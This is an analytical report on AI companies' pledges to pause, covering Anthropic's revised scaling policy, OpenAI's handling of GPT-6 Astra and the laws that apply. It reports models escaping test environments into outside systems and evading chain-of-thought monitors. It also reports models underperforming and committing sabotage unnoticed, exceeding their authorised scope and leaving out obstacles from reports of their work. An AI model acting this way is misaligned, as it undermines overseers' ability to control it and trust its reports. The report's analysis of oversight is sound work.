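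If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties make it harder for the company to proceed quietly, but neither requires it to stop.

### When would Anthropic still have to pause?

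An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. It promises to delay in two of them.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic in the lead" | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain catastrophic risk, but only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" over its rivals |
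| "Competitors have strong safety measures" | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make "strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and until then to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" |
| "General upleveling" | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost | "A significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but "we will not necessarily delay" |

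Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and four serious rivals. If all four are far behind, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all four have caught up and can make that case themselves, it must delay until it matches them. But if three can make the case and the fourth can't, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic rewrote the policy for this last situation, which may well be the most dangerous of the three.

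Both promises also require good evidence about other companies. Anthropic warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Under the text, it may continue if it is unsure how close or how careful a rival is. Under the first promise, a delay lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead, so it can end without any improvement in safety.

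The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. For now, Anthropic assesses models for this ability only in AI research. A model that could help design a new pandemic agent but couldn't speed up AI research that much would trigger neither promise. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even the measures it promises to take regardless of what competitors do.

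These conditions are worded the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the added sentence commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, so it can decide against one without breaking that commitment.

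Version 3.2, also from April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. That strengthens the checks on the company's account of its own risks, but it doesn't let the trust order a halt.

Anthropic has also revised the definition that triggers the promises. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), its models meet the definition if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

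The second test compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic's example of a normal year is a ninefold increase in "effective" scale, which combines computing power with more efficient algorithms. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the increase to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been without them, but the overall pace is no faster than before, so the model doesn't qualify under this test.

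Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress might not lead to. The distinction makes sense for that purpose, but readers could have taken version 3.0 to cover steady progress, and excluding it also limits when Anthropic must consider itself bound to delay.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

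Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a careless rival and needs nine months to make a dangerous model safe. If it pauses, nobody has such a model for six months. Then the rival releases one with weak safeguards, and for the last three months the pause protects people only from Anthropic's own model. Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead because the first six months are still valuable, but it no longer promises to continue the pause for the last three.

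People who worry about AI had made similar arguments before the company did. The forum essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that a global, enforced pause could significantly reduce catastrophic risk, while a pause in the West alone would have "more ambiguous impacts".

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0. He stresses that his views are his own. He thinks that if one developer paused, some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity rather than stop too.

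Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alarm governments into acting. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

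Karnofsky also considered the old requirements out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He cites RAND's judgement that no one can currently reach the highest of its security levels.

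When keeping a promise would hurt a company this much, the promise can also distort the findings that trigger it. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. The company's public record suggests that some of these decisions were close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

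Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the removed threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level. The timing fits Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but it also fits the critics' suspicion that a company will change a rule when its models come near it. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models. So the timing alone doesn't show that Opus 4.6 prompted the change.

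Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used its exception for competitors when necessary. Karnofsky rejects this because the company would have had two incompatible plans, and its staff wouldn't have known which to follow. He also expects that using the exception would have caused little alarm, and that other companies would have concluded they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

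### The case for keeping the promise

A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, because a company doesn't need a pledge to do what it would do anyway. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, giving up revenue and its place in the race, that sacrifice would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to address the collective problem. They don't expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway.

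Karnofsky's grey zone weakens this argument when a model's danger is uncertain, but less so when a company has clear evidence of danger. He accepts that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance. However, a company that waits to decide will do so when customers, investors and competitors are pressing it hardest to continue.

The most detailed objections appeared in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. One participant wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus, and that he should hold it to that commitment. Others had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then rule. One said Anthropic had broken a promise that people had based career decisions on.

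Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The recollections are anonymous or second-hand, so they can't settle what Anthropic's staff said. But he conceded that the company gave the impression of an unconditional promise and was responsible for doing so. He also pointed out that METR's original proposal in 2023 included an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. The written policy therefore supports his claim that the promise had limits, but his critics are right that Anthropic let people believe it had none.

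METR's escape clause was stricter than Anthropic's replacement in one respect. It called for a company that used it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that its development was no longer safe, while Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks in its reports. Karnofsky says he would now tone down METR's language about immediate danger, because he thinks METR overestimated how clearly tests would reveal that danger.

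Another commenter objected to dividing developers into careful and careless ones, arguing that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that matches a careless rival's pace is no longer careful, whatever its intentions. This is too strong if the company keeps better safeguards than the rival, as Anthropic says it will. But the commenter did find a weakness in the argument that the world is safer with responsible developers in the lead, because it is safer only if they behave differently once they are there.

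The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that retreats from such pledges by four companies, including Anthropic, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The same panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the best grade of any company, which suggests that the reviewers still valued the rest of the policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. That may explain why the verdict was so severe, but Anthropic's own text shows that the company removed the promise.

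### A more honest policy?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They say Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believe dropping the promise made less difference than it seemed to.

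They also value the Risk Reports, because models can be dangerous before release and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and its promise to try to match better ones elsewhere could encourage competition on safety. But they worry that rivals will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable.

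The honesty argument justifies telling the public that the company may not stop, but dropping the promise wasn't necessarily the only way to relieve the pressure Karnofsky describes. That pressure arises because the company that would have to pause also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. An independent body could make that decision instead, and Anthropic could keep the promise. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist for such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

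The policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, although the trust can now request one at other times. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. They would have liked it to make more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

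Some early evidence suggests that the roadmap produces results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared against bounties run between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get work done. But Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, and a company can meet every goal on such a roadmap without being ready for the models it is about to train.

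### Would the companies stop together?

If one company pausing alone achieves too little, the obvious alternative is for developers to pause together. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind supported this in mid-2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping under the same verifiable terms, and no company committed to stopping first.

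Under those conditions, careless rivals would not get ahead during the pause, but the companies would still have to agree to it. Suppose five companies each say they will stop if the other four do. All five can continue indefinitely without breaking their word, because none has seen the others stop. They would need a shared rule, such as that all five halt on the same day once an agreed inspector finds that any of them has a model able to automate AI research.

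The institute objects that the plan doesn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would act as judge. Any one of these gaps could defeat the plan. Without a trigger, every company can say that the time hasn't come. If nothing defines the end of the pause, cautious companies might fear that it would last forever, while others might declare it over as soon as they had fixed a minor fault. And with no judge to settle it, a single accusation of cheating could give every company a reason to resume.

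Anthropic's second promise to delay resembles a small version of such an agreement, because it applies when every relevant competitor takes strong precautions. It has the same weakness, because if all the leading companies adopted the clause and none could yet show that its models were safe, none would have to delay.

Anthropic has begun to address some of this. In its roadmap of 19 October 2026, it said that policies against dangerous releases may also need to address the speed of research, and it plans a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In November, Amodei, the company's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and measures against AI systems that improve their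 successors without human involvement, Scripps News reported. A law could provide the judge that the voluntary proposals lack. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to campaign harder for regulation.

### Can a conditional promise satisfy the Seoul pledge?

A promise to stop only if others do falls short of the Seoul text, because paragraph IV makes no exception for what rivals do. A company could support a coordinated pause and still comply if it also committed to stop whenever its own model's risk was too high.

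Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. Version 3.0 of its safety framework sets out what a developer should be able to show at each threshold, but Anthropic says of these standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The framework also lets Anthropic justify a risk by the benefits, which paragraph IV doesn't mention.

Anthropic's best defence is that it published the change and explained its reasons at length, as the preamble requires of companies that revise their approach. Like OpenAI, it could also argue that its limit covers only the risk it adds to the world, but it has not stated such a limit in a form anyone can check.

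Anthropic has dropped the rule, but Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that in his opinion it had never gone ahead with a high-risk system. Still, the signatories promised to decide in advance what they would do if faced with such a system, and Anthropic has left that decision open for a model that careless rivals can match.

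## Has a threshold ever made a company stop?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on its model Astra because tests suggested the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This is the closest any company is known to have come to stopping because of a capability threshold, but OpenAI kept developing Astra wherever the work met its new security rules. In the other main cases, the company added safeguards because of a threshold, held back for another reason, or went ahead.

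| Case | What the framework required at the time | What the company did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2: stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction | Released it with the stronger safeguards | Threshold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI, draft: capability thresholds, including for cyberattacks | Released it without a model card | No stop |
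| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3: no threshold for cyberattacks | Gave access only to selected organisations | Anthropic's own judgement of the danger |
| OpenAI's training runs, summer 2026 | OpenAI, Version 2: a review of safeguards that don't work as expected | Paused some training for two weeks | Security incident |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI, Version 2: a halt until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused some work, then released the model | Threshold and incident |
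| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, Version 2: safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk | Withheld the model | The model's behaviour |
| OpenAI's training runs, autumn 2026 | As for the summer pause | Paused training of its most capable models | Security incidents |
| Anthropic's training and tests, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3: a delay in two competitive situations | Postponed a stage of training and suspended some tests | Security |

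### Three releases before Astra

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of the if-then rule working as intended. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so it turned on its ASL-3 protections, including filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic had no reason to stop. It had also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The case shows that a threshold can lead a company to build safeguards before a release, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late.

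When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the only safety framework the company had published was its February draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. A month later, xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

Crossing a capability threshold is not in itself a breach, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report their safety tests. Outsiders therefore couldn't check at the time whether xAI had noticed that the model was above the thresholds, or what it had done about it. xAI could fairly reply that the draft didn't bind it, but that wouldn't excuse it from the Seoul commitments, which it had also signed.

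Anthropic limited **Claude Mythos Preview** to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. Version 3 of its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require this restriction. Anthropic can also widen access again without showing that the danger has fallen, because it never said what level of danger justified the restriction.

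### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI had a cyber threshold and had tied the Critical level to a halt in development. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework still applied when Astra appeared. In a separate framework for legal requirements, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The table combines OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September with the fuller account in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

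| Date in 2026 | What happened | What stopped or stayed on hold | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Work that OpenAI had cleared under new controls |
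| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra | Internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Activities that did |
| 18 August | OpenAI described its new safeguards and plans to revise the framework | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and a "significant number" of Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and testing |
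| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The same smaller runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI began the rollout | Most users' access to the strongest cyber features | Wider use of the model |

The incident and the threshold overlapped, but the threshold stopped some work that the incident alone might have allowed. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended this to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security level to Astra, and work that fell short had to wait.

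The cause of the longest delay is less clear. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the incident, the early evidence about Astra and the rapid progress of its internal research, but didn't say how much each delayed the large run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it postponed the next model more than the one OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the test material during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both.

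OpenAI chose the cautious reading of its definition of Critical, although this committed it to stronger safeguards shortly before a major release. A sceptic could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" hardened systems in that definition. In this case, at least, the company didn't use the vague wording to explain away an inconvenient result.

### Which safeguards met the Critical standard?

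OpenAI had not written a Critical standard into its framework. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for models at the High level and lists the security practices required for them, from limits on staff access to independent audits, but it has no such list for Critical models. The update OpenAI had planned would have been the natural place to add one.

The company instead set out its requirements in stages, in several posts:

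- **7 August.** OpenAI said it was introducing isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and more monitoring. It applied these to "higher-capability models" and didn't call them a Critical standard.
- **18 August.** OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. One was that a single breach should not be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.
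- **1 September.** OpenAI described the safeguards that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

The 1 September description comes closest to a Critical standard in these posts. It appeared on the day of the designation, four days after OpenAI restarted the large training run. OpenAI had set the security requirements for that run earlier, but it didn't say when they were complete or when it considered a Critical standard specified.

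OpenAI also gave no measure of "robustly" or "rapidly", but its August account of the monitoring system includes a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule for stopping is more precise than any in the framework. But if both steps take the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system flags its activity.

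OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further safeguards for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and required each new version to pass an alignment test and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. These measures address internal use, where many other frameworks have a gap.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

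The clause calls for a halt to "further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reinterpreted this as a rule for individual workloads, so each training run or test had to stop until it met the new requirements. If 40 of 100 Astra workloads had met the requirements, OpenAI's rule would have stopped the other 60, while a full halt would have stopped all 100.

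OpenAI could argue that the clause wasn't triggered in August, because it didn't designate Astra as Critical until 1 September. By then it had its safeguards in place, so it had nothing left to halt. On this reading, the clause remains untested, and a company could keep developing a model until it finished evaluating it, even if the early results were alarming.

OpenAI's framework makes that reading hard to defend. In a section on internal use and further development, OpenAI promised to treat models that are "forecasted to reach" Critical with extreme caution and to require additional safeguards. If a company cannot rule out that a model is Critical, it should at least treat the model as forecast to be Critical. Because the section mentions safeguards but not a halt, it supports OpenAI's decision to tighten security on 7 August but does not settle whether all development had to stop.

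Another defence is that OpenAI satisfied the clause immediately, because it specified the standard on 7 August in the same announcement as the finding. This is consistent with the wording of the clause, which requires only specified safeguards. But OpenAI was still gathering evidence of alignment on 18 August, and it said on 1 September that it had held back the larger runs while it established higher bars. It wouldn't have needed to set higher bars afterwards if the August list had been the whole standard.

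OpenAI's approach was stricter than its clause in one respect, because each workload had to wait until the new controls were in place. It also allowed safety research on Astra to continue, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. A complete halt would have delayed the research OpenAI needed to make the model safer.

OpenAI continued development while it wrote the conditions for continuing, although a reader of the framework would have expected it to stop first. In its August posts, it didn't explain how it understood the halt clause or announce that it was applying the clause differently. On 1 September it described the consequence of the designation as "stronger safeguards during development and before release", without mentioning a halt.

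### How good was the evidence for releasing Astra?

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards met its framework's requirement for release, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent would not necessarily succeed, because OpenAI has further protections, including classifiers that look for misuse. But it published no figure that the whole system had to reach.

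OpenAI also ran a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. Each model could attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

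OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed.

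These findings matter because monitoring was one of the conditions under which OpenAI let work on Astra continue. OpenAI replies that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. That argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable. If they aren't, the next safeguard is monitoring, which is less effective against Astra than it was against Sol.

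Before Astra's release, outside organisations tested some of its abilities, including the security company Irregular for cyber and SecureBio for biology. OpenAI reports that Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two tests of virology knowledge, 57.8 and 57.7 per cent, but scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test. Such tests help to establish how dangerous a model is, but not how strong its safeguards have to be, which was the harder question in Astra's case.

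In the biology section of the system card, OpenAI also set provisional numerical thresholds on four tests. Reaching them would point to Critical biological capability, and Astra scored below all four. On predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, for example, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds for the three newest tests, and it expects to change the figures.

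The thresholds for the new tests appeared in the same document as Astra's results. If OpenAI published the thresholds before testing the next model, readers could confirm that the company hadn't adjusted them to fit the score.

OpenAI limited the release by initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and it planned to expand access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's posts about the launch don't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, so they don't show whether the advisers and the leadership agreed.

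### Incidents have stopped more work than thresholds

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI suspended training because of a breach caused by models it hadn't designated as Critical, so the halt clause didn't apply to them. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, wasn't involved. OpenAI's framework requires the company to review safeguards that don't work as expected, but not to pause after an incident.

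In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after agents again reached outside systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief but reported on 17 November that training had resumed "only recently". That suggests the pause lasted weeks, though some of the work may have restarted sooner.

OpenAI resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. In November, it said it now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. A company could have named this kind of safeguard in advance as a condition for training a Critical model. OpenAI adopted it after repeated incidents showed that its earlier containment wasn't good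 enough.

Anthropic's models also reached third-party systems during tests, and in November the company disclosed that it had temporarily suspended some evaluations that gave models internet access. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an Exame article relaying an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic had also postponed a stage of pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, to strengthen security. Neither step matches the two situations in which Anthropic's policy promises a delay, because both situations depend on what competitors are doing.

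Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions at the two companies. Employees described unreleased models that were more capable but harder to control, and said some might never be released to the public. The companies were discussing options that included keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of still more advanced ones. Exame reported that, as of 24 November, neither company had announced a general suspension of releases. Scripps News reported that by the end of the month Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

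Such a pause doesn't cover training or internal use, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk. If the main concern is the models' own behaviour, as the employees' accounts suggest, the company also needs a rule for when to stop training them or using them internally.

Outside pressure may have contributed to all these decisions. When OpenAI announced its August changes, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and other laboratories faced growing scrutiny over models that had escaped their test environments. Competition gave the companies a reason not to pause. Bloomberg described intense competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The companies said they paused for safety and security reasons. The timing supports that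 explanation, but it doesn't show whether they would have paused for as long if nobody outside had known about the incidents.

### Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told reporters that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

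This decision is the strongest evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons. The update was finished, and OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI said it was concerned about how the model behaved. Under its framework, that behavior bears on whether safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. No new capability threshold appears to have prompted the decision.

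The framework partly supports the decision. Among the properties that could justify releasing a dangerous model, OpenAI lists "instruction alignment", which means the model consistently understands and follows instructions. A model that exceeds its authority lacks that property. But OpenAI didn't publish a score that GPT-6.1 had failed to reach, and its explanation also covered how well the model communicated, which is partly a matter of product quality.

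On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was also Critical in cybersecurity and was its first public release rated High for AI self-improvement. A High rating doesn't trigger the halt clause. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. thezvi credited OpenAI for acknowledging the High rating but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

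Some of GPT-6.2's test results make it hard to tell what standard GPT-6.1 had failed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported on its work, then released GPT-6.2, which OpenAI found was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, though OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

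The two decisions may still be consistent, because GPT-6.2 could have been much better than GPT-6.1 at both reporting and staying within its scope. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both models' scores on the same tests and the minimum it required for release.

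## Does the law make a promise to stop enforceable?

California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a promise to stop has legal force only if the company chose to write one. These states don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra by its own decision, and no regulator had set a standard that the model failed. The European Union goes further than the states through a code of practice, whose signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

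| Instrument | Must the company set thresholds? | Must they be measurable? | Must the company stop? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (fines since August 2026) | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes, for the code's risk tiers | Yes, if it signs the code and finds the risk unacceptable | European Commission: up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
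| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | It must describe how it sets them | No | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | It must describe "in detail" how it sets them | Not expressly | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | It must describe how it sets them | No | Only if its own framework requires it | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million, in the engrossed bill |

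### The European rule on proceeding

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act doesn't set danger thresholds for these risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting describe the code as "a voluntary tool", so a company may decline to sign it and show that it complies by other means.

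Under Commitment 4 of the code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using a model. Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, a condition that Commitment 4's wording might not impose on its own. Otherwise the signatory must first reduce the risks, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The rule therefore covers training, internal use, release and continued service, stages that the Seoul signatories never clearly separated.

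The code also requires measurable risk tiers, but each signatory defines its own tiers and judges its own model. Suppose a company decides that the risk of cyberattacks is unacceptable only if a model can break into ten out of ten hardened test networks. This threshold is measurable, since anyone with access to the networks could repeat the test, but a model that broke into nine would still pass. The company has to justify its criteria, which gives officials a written justification they can challenge.

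Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. To do so, it has to show that a company breached the AI Act, for instance by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Departing from the code isn't enough on its own. But if a signatory found a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, its own finding would be much of the evidence for a breach.

Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that refuses. An authority outside the company can therefore demand a halt, at least to sales in Europe. But these duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company that let only its own staff use a dangerous model might fall outside them.

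### California holds companies to their own text

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish basic information about a new model but doesn't need a framework.

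The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Another is reviewing whether mitigations are adequate before the company deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", a decision many voluntary frameworks neglect. But the Act doesn't require the company to hold back a model if the review finds its mitigations inadequate, so a company could comply by describing a review that never leads to a refusal.

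The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
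- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature put a figure on severity but not on probability, so each company still decides how much risk is too much.

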